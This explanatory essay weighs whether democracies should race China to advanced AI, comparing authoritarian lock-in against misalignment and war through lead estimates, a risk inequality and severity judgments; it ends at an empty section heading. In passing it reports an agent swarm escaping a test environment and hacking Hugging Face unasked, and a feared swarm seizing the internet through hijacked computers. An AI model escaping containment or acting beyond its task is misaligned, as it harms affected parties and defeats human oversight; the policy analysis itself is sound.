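# Racing for AI leadership: the risk of authoritarian lock-in against the risks of misalignment and war

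## The choice between racing and restraint

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest models, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. People who work on AI policy disagree about how hard democracies should compete. Some hold that democracies must build the most powerful systems first, because an authoritarian government that got there first could use them to make its rule permanent, at home and perhaps everywhere. Others answer that racing is itself dangerous, because it leaves less time to make the systems safe and may frighten a rival into war.

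Fears of authoritarian lock-in and fears of misalignment and war can both be justified. A government may then have to accept more of one danger to reduce the other. How much it should accept depends on how large each danger is and how much racing changes each.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI could, for example, do the work of a drug company's whole research department, from reading the literature to designing the trials. Present systems already do parts of such jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the big AI companies.

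A lead is how far ahead of its rival's AI a side is, in months or in capability. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US–China competition, estimates that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026. But a single figure can't fully describe a lead. Stefan Bauschard points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that one country can have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. For Bauschard, a difference in capability matters when it changes what one side can do to the other.

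Racing means speeding up one's own AI development, mainly to beat a rival, and accepting fewer precautions to do so. For example, a laboratory is racing if it cuts a two-month safety test to two weeks because a competitor is about to release a model.

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The usual illustration is the 1991 Gulf War, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops were dug in. A US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. The war shows how lopsided a technological gap can make a battle, but it doesn't demonstrate a full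 decisive strategic advantage, because the coalition defeated only one country, which had no nuclear weapons.

Authoritarian lock-in is authoritarian rule that AI makes so secure that it lasts indefinitely. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to shoot. Aschenbrenner imagines a ruler replacing them with millions of robotic police, built to obey one person perfectly, and using AI systems to check every citizen for disloyalty.

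An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which humans can no longer correct misaligned AI and it disempowers or kills humanity. The Hugging Face incident was far less severe and injured no one.

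### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's version of the case starts from superintelligence, AI well beyond the human level, which would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers. They might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as large a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq, and if AI improved itself quickly enough, a lead of months might be enough. Aschenbrenner does not think nuclear weapons would protect the country that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. Aschenbrenner also argued that China had a clear path to compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms.

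The second half of Aschenbrenner's argument is that a large lead leaves time for safety. A country only two months ahead would rush, while one two years ahead could stop for, say, six months at a critical moment to check that its systems are under control. Once the United States was certain to win, it could offer its adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner sees little hope in an earlier treaty, because either side could gain everything by breaking it with a secret crash programme. The case for racing therefore depends partly on the leader actually stopping to make these checks. Aschenbrenner also concedes that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially.

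The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but lay out its logic with some care. They find four assumptions underneath it:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing already, or will.

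If all four hold, the situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of how two parties who each follow their self-interest can reach a result that both dislike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each side 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both sides race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Only the order of the numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model, largely because they think each side can influence whether the other races.

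Proponents of racing also make three supporting arguments. The first is that aligned AGI would bring large benefits, such as cures for diseases, and that it is better to have them early. The second is that safety researchers may need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, in which case slowing AI would also slow safety work. The third is that AI that speeds up AI research could help turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

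Anthropic's paper of May 2026 describes two versions of the year 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and has stopped "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the second, the United States has done little. Chinese models are a few months behind, the Chinese state puts them to use faster, and cheap Chinese systems run much of the computing in poorer countries. Anthropic argues that computing power decides which version comes about, whereas Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that China would cope with inferior chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and it attributes China's small lag to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and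 distillation. Anthropic also sells the models that Chinese laboratories distil, so the measures it recommends would protect its own business, which is a reason to check its figures against other sources.

The company writes that calling the competition a "race" can give the false impression of a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, by contrast, argue that a race needs a defined end, and that a decisive strategic advantage is the only plausible one. Without it, they note, the winner cannot dominate the losers, who may catch up in time.

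If the AI race has a finish line, reaching it a month late could mean permanent subjection, and almost any risk might look worth taking to avoid that. If it has none, a month's delay may mean losing roughly a month's advantage. Anthropic does not consistently describe the race as having no finish line, since it also writes of a chance to "lock in" a lead and of an advantage in computing power that compounds into a durable lead in AI.

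### Holding both fears

Four months after that paper, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI to advance more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm would do, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposes a three-step plan for pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

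In the same essay, Amodei also expresses the older fear that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A passage that Bauschard quotes from the essay says a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and Amodei wants democracies to slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for the same reason. In January 2026, the news site Semafor was already summarising Amodei's view as a demand that democracies move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

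Critics have objected from both sides. The headline of Leavy (2026) calls Anthropic's AI slowdown plan "a gift to China". Bauschard objects that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them. That objection is strong against anyone who counts the benefits of winning the race without asking whether the winner would control its AI. It is weaker against the September essay as a whole, which proposes slowing down because control is in doubt.

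### A lead, a race and a slower rival

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating having a lead, racing to widen it, and slowing the rival down. Suppose, for illustration, that American models are six months ahead. If American laboratories race by dropping two months of safety testing, their lead grows to eight months. If chip controls instead delay Chinese laboratories by six months, the lead grows to twelve months without any cut to American testing. If the Americans instead spend three extra months on testing, they are still three months ahead. Their lead has allowed them a larger safety margin, which is the time and effort left for making a system safe before people use it or a stronger one replaces it.

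The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic describes would come mostly from slowing the rival. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and the export of American AI. It does not ask American laboratories to take fewer precautions, and it warns that neck-and-neck competition would push them to do so. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as one of a racing state's two priorities, along with refusing limits on itself. A critic who uses their definition and a defender of Anthropic's programme can easily end up discussing different policies, with the critic attacking skipped safety tests and the defender supporting chip controls.

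A side can also stay ahead without racing. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American advantage lies more in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China, than in a few months' lead in research. One leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, the United States could run its research below full speed and stay ahead. Parrack adds that rushing has not reliably sped up progress, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026.

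Slowing China is also dangerous. Bauschard observes that Beijing could see a very large American lead as a reason to act while it still can.

### The comparison

These considerations fit into one inequality. Racing is better than a stated alternative when

> (fall in the probability of authoritarian lock-in × severity of lock-in) > (added probability of loss of control × severity of loss of control) + (added probability of great-power war × severity of war).

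Severity is the fraction of a good future's value that an outcome destroys, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The inequality follows from comparing the two policies' expected losses. A policy's expected loss is the sum of each catastrophe's probability times its severity, and the better policy has the smaller sum. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves the three differences above. The first runs in the opposite direction from the other two because racing is supposed to make lock-in less likely and the other catastrophes more likely.

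The simple form treats the three catastrophes as separate, although a war could end in a dictatorship. It also assumes that each catastrophe is as bad under racing as under restraint. It leaves out the benefits of getting AGI early, which a proponent of racing could add to the left side.

This calculation depends on added risk, the difference between a risk if one races and the same risk under the alternative. Someone may believe that misaligned AI will probably destroy humanity, but that belief gives no reason against racing if the probability is the same under the alternative. Likewise, the horror of a permanent dictatorship is no reason to race if racing would not change its probability. The reduction in lock-in risk must also be a net one, because lock-in would also occur if the winning democracy turned its AI on its own citizens. A lead would avert lock-in only through several steps,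 any of which can fail.

These probabilities depend on how people build and govern AI, which is why Amodei objects to imagining it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". They also depend on how the rival responds.

For the same reason, the alternative to racing must be specified. "Not racing" could mean that the United States stops while China continues, that it slows down only as far as its lead allows, that it keeps its safety tests and tightens chip controls, or that both countries accept limits they can verify. Racing might be better than the first option and worse than the others. Even Bauschard, a critic of the race, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, so showing that racing is better than stopping alone does little to settle whether to race.

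Whether racing is justified can also depend on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's self-interest from the claim that it is morally right, which they interpret in cosmopolitan terms as good for the world. The moral claim also requires the premise that the world would be much better off if this nation won, for instance because a liberal democracy would be far less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner offers an impartial reason of this sort, defending democracy on the grounds that we are uncertain which values are right and so should value a system that can correct its errors.

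The severities in the inequality depend on whether we count only American interests or everyone's. A war over Taiwan that never reached American soil would be much worse for the world than for Americans. American domination of everyone else might not harm Americans at all but greatly harm other peoples. Loss of control is among the most severe outcomes from either standpoint because it would harm everyone. Lock-in confined to China would do limited harm to the United States and immense harm to more than a billion people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the self-interested version of the case for racing because it is less demanding than the moral version, and they hold that the same arguments undermine both. This does not follow automatically, because if racing could prevent a lock-in confined to China, it might be justified by everyone's interests even if it were not justified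 by American interests alone.

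## How a democratic lead might prevent lasting authoritarian rule

Racing can prevent a worldwide authoritarian lock-in only if four things are true. Racing has to change which country gets the most powerful AI first. Being first has to give that country a decisive strategic advantage. An authoritarian winner has to use the advantage to dominate others, and its rule then has to last. The fall in the probability of lock-in is roughly

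> (fall in the probability that the authoritarian state is first) × (probability that being first is decisive) × (probability that the winner uses its advantage to dominate others) × (probability that its rule lasts).

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Any risk of lock-in by a democratic winner would have to be subtracted from the total. The formula covers only worldwide lock-in, so it leaves out a dictatorship that secures itself at home, which can skip most of these steps.

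### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. In April 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. CAISI compared publicly released models, so its figure doesn't include any lead in unreleased ones. The technology executive Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, put the gap that spring at only two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months.

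In July the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that the American lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a widely watched comparison of chatbots, and it cost 40% less. But its results varied from task to task. The Decoder reported that it came first in a ranking of code for websites, yet solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test on which some American models score close to 90%. In British and American government tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Hacking is much closer to military power than web design is, so the cyber result is probably more relevant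 to a decisive advantage.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models, which anyone can download, with models that companies keep to themselves. Many of the best open models are Chinese. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Percentages are even harder to interpret, because a small percentage gap can correspond to a lag of months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, gives a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, where leading models scored around 150 at the end of 2025, a gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months in early 2026.

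The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack estimates that the United States now has about nine times as much as China, and the gap in new production is larger. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of the memory, it would reach only about 11%. Given these estimates, the figures Anthropic cites for Huawei, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, don't look too low.

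The United States could lose much of this advantage by allowing chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington had permitted such sales, but Graylin wrote in the spring that apparently none had gone through, and that Beijing was requiring its companies to seek approval to buy. Chips also reach China through smugglers, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth came through Malaysia.

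Chinese companies have also used advanced chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has imposed licensing requirements to restrict their access to large amounts of this computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses all overseas access. Another Chinese laboratory, Z.AI, missed its November date for a new flagship, partly because American companies had become better at stopping distillation, and the new rule could delay that model into 2027. However, a shortage of chips also gives laboratories a reason to use them more efficiently. Z.AI did release a smaller model, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

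### What racing would add

The effect of racing is separate from that of chip controls and defences against distillation. If Chinese laboratories would act the same whether or not America raced, racing changes the winner only where China would otherwise have won by less time than racing saves America. Saving two months, for example, would not change the winner if America would have won anyway or if China would have won by a year.

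A rough calculation shows how much depends on the existing lead. It assumes that racing saves two months and that the American lead when AGI arrives follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The last column matters if a decisive advantage requires a lead of at least six months.

| Expected US lead without racing | Chance that China is first | Chance that China is first by six months or more |
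|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 43%; 31% with racing | 12%; 7% with racing |
| 7 months | 12%; 7% with racing | 1.5%; 0.6% with racing |
| 18 months | 0.1%; less with racing | close to zero either way |

If the United States has a seven-month lead, which is Epoch AI's average, racing lowers the chance that China is first by about five percentage points and the chance of a six-month Chinese lead by only about one. Racing has more than twice the effect in a close contest, so someone who thinks Kimi K3 erased the American lead has a stronger reason to favor racing than someone who accepts CAISI's estimate of eight months.

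Two months may also be too high an estimate, given the delays that Parrack attributes to rushing. There are also ways to gain time without racing. If Moonshot's release interval really did double, each new model would arrive at least six months later, without American laboratories having skipped any tests.

### Whether being first is decisive

The argument that a few months could be decisive depends on AI doing AI research. Better models write code and run experiments for the next models, which arrive sooner and speed up the work again. If this feedback made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, thinks that the first superintelligences might shut down older militaries by hacking alone. Anthropic adds that research uses a lot of computing power, so the side with more chips would also find more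 improvements. Its current example is Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

But a rival can start the same feedback. If it does so six months later with equal resources, it stays six months behind, and the gap in capability shrinks again when progress slows. The leader would have to make its temporary advantage permanent before then. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that nobody knows what would start such feedback, what its limits are, or whether it would arrive soon enough to matter. If progress is more continuous, the follower faces an opponent with somewhat better weapons at each point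 and has time to respond.

Copying also shortens leads. Graylin points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and that software is much harder to guard than fissile material. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, and tests in which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched its hacking ability. Aschenbrenner worries that Chinese spies might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and that China might then use the model to automate its own research with less caution than the American developers. A laboratory that races with poor security also speeds up whoever steals from it. But some forms of copying are easier than others, and Z.AI's delay suggests that companies can make distillation harder.

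Armies also need time to put a new model to use. According to Graylin, approving a model for classified American military work can take more than 12 months, and planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. A six-month American lead could therefore end before the military can use the model. But Anthropic expects a regime to field new capabilities in autonomous targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". Both could be right, because Graylin also says that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. In that case China might get more military use out of a short lead than America would, which would increase the danger of losing the race and reduce the protection America gets from winning it.

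Military superiority does not guarantee control. Mateusz mentions Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the governments it wanted. North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, is an even more extreme case. Its few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact, and an industrial state's enormous advantage over them has not been enough to impose outside values by morally acceptable means. A government prepared to kill the islanders could easily take the island, and an authoritarian winner might use methods that a democracy would refuse to use. These cases are therefore better evidence of what America could do with a lead than of what China could do. Unlike the weaker sides in these cases, China or the United States could also answer an attack with nuclear weapons, if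 those still worked.

A democracy can prevent domination without being able to dominate anyone, so staying close to its rival in AI may be enough to prevent a worldwide lock-in. If it is three months behind but its missiles, power grid and communications still function, its rival has no decisive advantage.

### What a winner would do with a year

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. In this scenario, the victory shows everyone that AGI is possible and gives them strong reasons to build it before it is too late. China declares a national emergency and expects to have its own AGI in a year. During that year, the United States has millions of AGIs and has to decide what they should do.

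Gwern lists several options for the United States. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, or seek a UN ban on rival AGIs and bomb the Chinese mainland. It could placate China by sharing or licensing the technology. It could also do nothing and enjoy economic growth of more than 10% until the Chinese systems arrive. Asking the AGIs for a plan would not help if the government would refuse to carry out any plan that could work. Gwern compares the situation with 1945, when the United States had the atomic bomb and no agreed way to stop others from getting one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking Moscow at once, which might at least have preserved the monopoly but had no chance of happening.

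If the winner does nothing with its lead, a democratic lead only postpones the authoritarian AGI by a year. One answer from proponents is the settlement with rivals that Aschenbrenner proposes. Mateusz finds a similar idea in Amodei's earlier essay Machines of Loving Grace, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage and then share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries that support the coalition. Both plans work only if the rival would rather accept terms than spend a year catching up, and if the leader keeps its promises after winning.

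Less ambitiously, the leading country could spend the year on defence. Anthropic says that the makers of Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A country that spent a year repairing its software this way, and building defences against drones and engineered diseases, would be harder to subdue when the rival caught up, and it would not need to attack anyone. Of the answers to Gwern, this one requires the least from the rival, although defences built against one generation of AI may not hold against the next.

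### Whether an authoritarian winner would dominate others

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. The evidence for expecting worse is that the party has detained a million Uyghurs, crushed Hong Kong's freedoms and said it aims to take Taiwan. Most of this, though, concerns territory that Beijing regards as its own. It shows that the party is willing to use force against people who resist its rule, but it is much weaker evidence that the party plans to govern Brazil or France.

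As of early 2025, Mateusz had found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party that it sought AI capable of world domination. China wanted to lead in AI and use it to strengthen its economy and armed forces, but it appeared more interested in particular applications than in general intelligence. This is some evidence that the party had no plan for world domination, though a secret plan would not appear in public documents, and its position may have changed since. A state might also dominate the world once it could, even if it had never planned to. Aschenbrenner thinks that anyone with superintelligence would find the power to crush opposition hard to resist, which is a reason to worry about American leaders too.

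A country can also dominate others without conquering them. China already exports surveillance technology that, according to Anthropic, has helped rulers elsewhere stifle dissent. If China had the best AI, it might dictate its neighbours' foreign policies and keep friendly dictators in power without governing their countries itself. Many people would lose their freedom, but countries outside China's control could survive and oppose it. If domination includes this kind of control, it is more likely to happen but less likely to last.

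### How AI could keep a dictatorship in power

Besides soldiers and police, a dictator needs informers to report on their neighbours and officials to decide whom to arrest. They too can leak secrets or change sides, so the more people a dictator needs, the more have to stay loyal.

AI could take over these jobs one at a time. Much of the surveillance is already automated. Anthropic notes that security agencies in Xinjiang combine facial recognition with biometric records and monitoring of communications. Better language models could read every message and write a file on every citizen, which would take an enormous secret police without AI. Aschenbrenner expects that once robots had replaced the police and soldiers as well, there would be "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". If machines also did most of the economy's work, a general strike would lose much of its force.

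That would deal with rebellious subjects, but a regime also has to survive the death of its ruler. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), argues that succession has been a major weakness of totalitarian states. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and China moved away from totalitarianism under their own leaders, after Stalin and Mao died and less zealous successors took over. Caplan also thinks free and richer countries abroad weaken such a regime, because its people and even its leaders can see how much better others live.

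Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), explain how AGI could solve the problem of succession. An institution could preserve a ruler's values in an AI system, or perhaps in a detailed digital copy of the ruler's mind. Unlike a human heir, a digital file need not change, because error-correcting codes can repair damaged data and copies in many places protect it against fire or sabotage. When a new question came up, the institution could restart an original copy and ask what it would have wanted. It could also check its working AIs against that copy and replace any whose goals had drifted. They conclude that it is technically feasible for such an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they do not argue that this is likely.

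Such a regime could still end in several ways. It depends on AI that reliably does what the ruler wants, and a country that has just won a hurried race may not have it. Misaligned enforcers could bring down the dictatorship, though humans might then lose control to the AI instead of gaining freedom. Coups would also remain possible with robotic police. The main threat would come from the few people who can change the robots' instructions instead of from the army, and one of those people might need far fewer accomplices than a general does today. Outsiders might hack the system. A ruler might have a change of heart, or choose a human heir because handing power to a machine felt like abdication. Most of these possibilities would disappear once the ruler had installed a well-protected AI successor, so such a regime would probably be easiest to overthrow in its early years.

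### Lock-in at home and lock-in of the world

The Communist Party already governs China, and to make its rule there permanent it would need AI good enough to watch and control its citizens, but not the best AI in the world. Graylin notes that small Chinese models that run on an iPhone perform at about the level of the best models of a year earlier. If automated repression becomes possible at some level of capability, a China seven months behind the United States will reach that level seven months after it. An American lead would therefore only delay lock-in within China, unless the United States used the time to intervene or to bargain for limits. Chip controls might do more, because monitoring more than a billion people takes a great deal of computing power even with a mediocre model.

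A democratic lead could make the most difference in preventing a worldwide lock-in, which needs all the steps in the formula. A worldwide lock-in would also probably last longer than a dictatorship in one country, which would still have to reckon with foreign armies, foreign hackers and the example of freer societies. The most durable institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe has enough economic and military power to defeat any outside threat. Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate rose to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and dropped to 0.1% if the number did not fall at all. These are guesses from before modern AI, and AI that could replace both enforcers and heirs would be a reason to raise them. Still, the 250-fold difference suggests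 that most of the protection comes from keeping several independent powers in existence.

A democratic lead may therefore help people in China indirectly, by keeping other countries free. Over decades, that could matter a good deal if the regime still depends on people whose loyalty could weaken when they compare China with prosperous democracies. It may make no difference if the regime's police, soldiers and future leaders are all machines.

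## How bad each outcome would be

A worldwide dictatorship whose police, soldiers and rulers were all machines might never end. In that respect it would be more like extinction than war, and some philosophers put it in the same category as extinction.

### Permanent and recoverable disasters

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of its potential for a good future. Bostrom's 2002 list of such risks included a repressive totalitarian world government. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

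This reasoning depends on how long humanity could last. If it could last for millions of years, nearly all the people who might ever live would be born in later centuries. Extinction would prevent them from being born, and a permanent dictatorship could make their lives much worse.

After most wars, by contrast, the survivors can rebuild. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in history, but about seven billion people would remain, along with libraries, seeds and the knowledge of how to make antibiotics. The Black Death killed at least a quarter of Europe's population in the 14th century, and European civilisation recovered. Recovery from a nuclear war could be harder, because it would also destroy factories and could ruin harvests for years. Still, a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is worldwide and irreversible. A war could also end with the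 victor setting up a permanent dictatorship. A calculation should count that dictatorship under either war or lock-in, but not both.

The severities also depend on whose lives count. Someone who considers only people alive today might rate extinction 1, a brutal world dictatorship 0.5, and a nuclear war that kills a billion people 0.2. Someone who counts all future generations equally might rate them 1, 0.95 and 0.02. With these illustrative numbers, the war is two-fifths as bad as the dictatorship in the first case and about a fiftieth as bad in the second. *Existential risk is badly named*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that concern about extinction and collapse makes sense on many more moral theories than concern about flawed futures does. Someone unsure which theory is right therefore has some reason to give loss of control more weight than lock-in.

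Loss of control could have a severity below 1. Misaligned AI might take all power from humans but leave them alive, or it might kill them and build a civilisation of its own. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that a focus on humanity does not exclude the value of other animals or of "successors to Homo sapiens". An AI civilisation might preserve part of the future's value if the AIs had lives worth living, but the loss could be total if they felt nothing and pursued some worthless goal. The simplest assumption is total loss, which gives a severity of 1.

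### How much worse a Chinese-led future would be

The value of preventing a Chinese victory is the difference between that future and the one that would replace it. Suppose a Chinese-led future would achieve 40% of what a good future could, and an American-led one 60%. The Chinese-led future then has a severity of 0.6, but replacing it with the American one gains only 0.2. Estimates of this gap also assume that AI will obey its owners. If it doesn't, who built it matters much less.

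*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) suggests that repression, the most obvious reason to fear a future led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), might ease. A government that no one could overthrow would have less to fear from protest, and tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent. The blogger Scott Alexander argues similarly in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, which would be impossible against a ruler with such powerful technology.

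Fear of revolt explains only some of what the party does, though, since it has also restricted video games and boy bands, which were unlikely to cause one. OscarD concedes that secure authoritarian governments have seldom relaxed their control, and that free speech is worth less when it cannot change anything. OscarD also argues that the persecution of minorities would affect a tiny share of trillions of future people, because the party might have assimilated the minorities by force or left them out of its settlements in space. But a government's treatment of minorities is evidence of how it would treat anyone else without power, which in the far future could include enormous numbers of digital minds.

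Ordinary welfare may differ little between a CCP-led future and an American-led one. Superintelligent planners might run a centralised economy well enough to avoid disasters like the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions. OscarD tentatively expects the average person in a CCP-led future to live fairly well. In a reply, Joseph Chu argues that a communist party might share the wealth more evenly, whereas in America the owners of AI companies could keep nearly everything and leave everyone else on a basic income that the owners could withdraw at will.

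The same disagreement appears in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a debate that Tomás B. opened on the forum LessWrong. (USG is the US government.) One participant considers a fair distribution of resources at least 100 times as important as American-style free speech. Another answers that Xi opposes "welfarism" because he thinks handouts make people lazy. OscarD argues that once AI does all the work, a government will no longer need its people's labour, so their best protection may be political power, which requires democracy. This is a strong argument for preferring a democratic winner, provided that its citizens keep their power.

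OscarD thinks most of the gap comes from moral progress. Over recent centuries, people have extended their concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and OscarD believes most of these changes began in the West. If the future contains vast numbers of animals or digital minds, a society's willingness to extend its concern further could matter more than anything else about it. The historical evidence is thin. OscarD calls the claim about the West an impression and notes that the Soviet Union drew women into paid work earlier than the West did. Chu points to Mohism, an ancient Chinese philosophy that emphasised human equality and judged actions by their consequences, much as utilitarians did two thousand years later. Taiwan, which shares China's cultural heritage and has become a liberal democracy, is evidence that the problem is the party's rule and not Chinese culture.

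The argument from pluralism, where many groups can hold and promote different values, is better because it does not require the West to be morally ahead. People today are probably wrong about some important moral questions, just as people who accepted slavery were. Critics in a pluralistic society can point out an error and persuade others, while in a dictatorship the error may last as long as the ruler believes it. A participant in the LessWrong debate adds that American voters would get several chances to change course while AI transformed the economy.

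One of OscarD's readers objects that China's leaders have changed their worldview several times in the past century. They have, but the largest change followed Mao's death, and an AI successor that preserved the ruler's values might prevent another such change. There would be no lock-in if leaders still died and their successors could change course.

Tomás B. is neither American nor Chinese and asks what life under each system would be like for a non-citizen. Elections and courts mainly protect a country's own people, so Brazilians living under American domination would have no vote in American elections. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several. However, China has had much less ability to fight far from its borders. The computer scientist Wei Dai, also replying to OscarD, might slightly prefer the CCP-led future but considers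 both futures extremely risky.

The gap is therefore large only if the best futures are much better than merely comfortable ones and the American winner remains pluralistic. Even then, racing puts the whole gap at stake only if it changes who dominates. Another participant in the LessWrong debate suggests the choice is more often between China getting AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States and getting it 3 to 6 months after.

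### Whether a democratic winner would stay democratic

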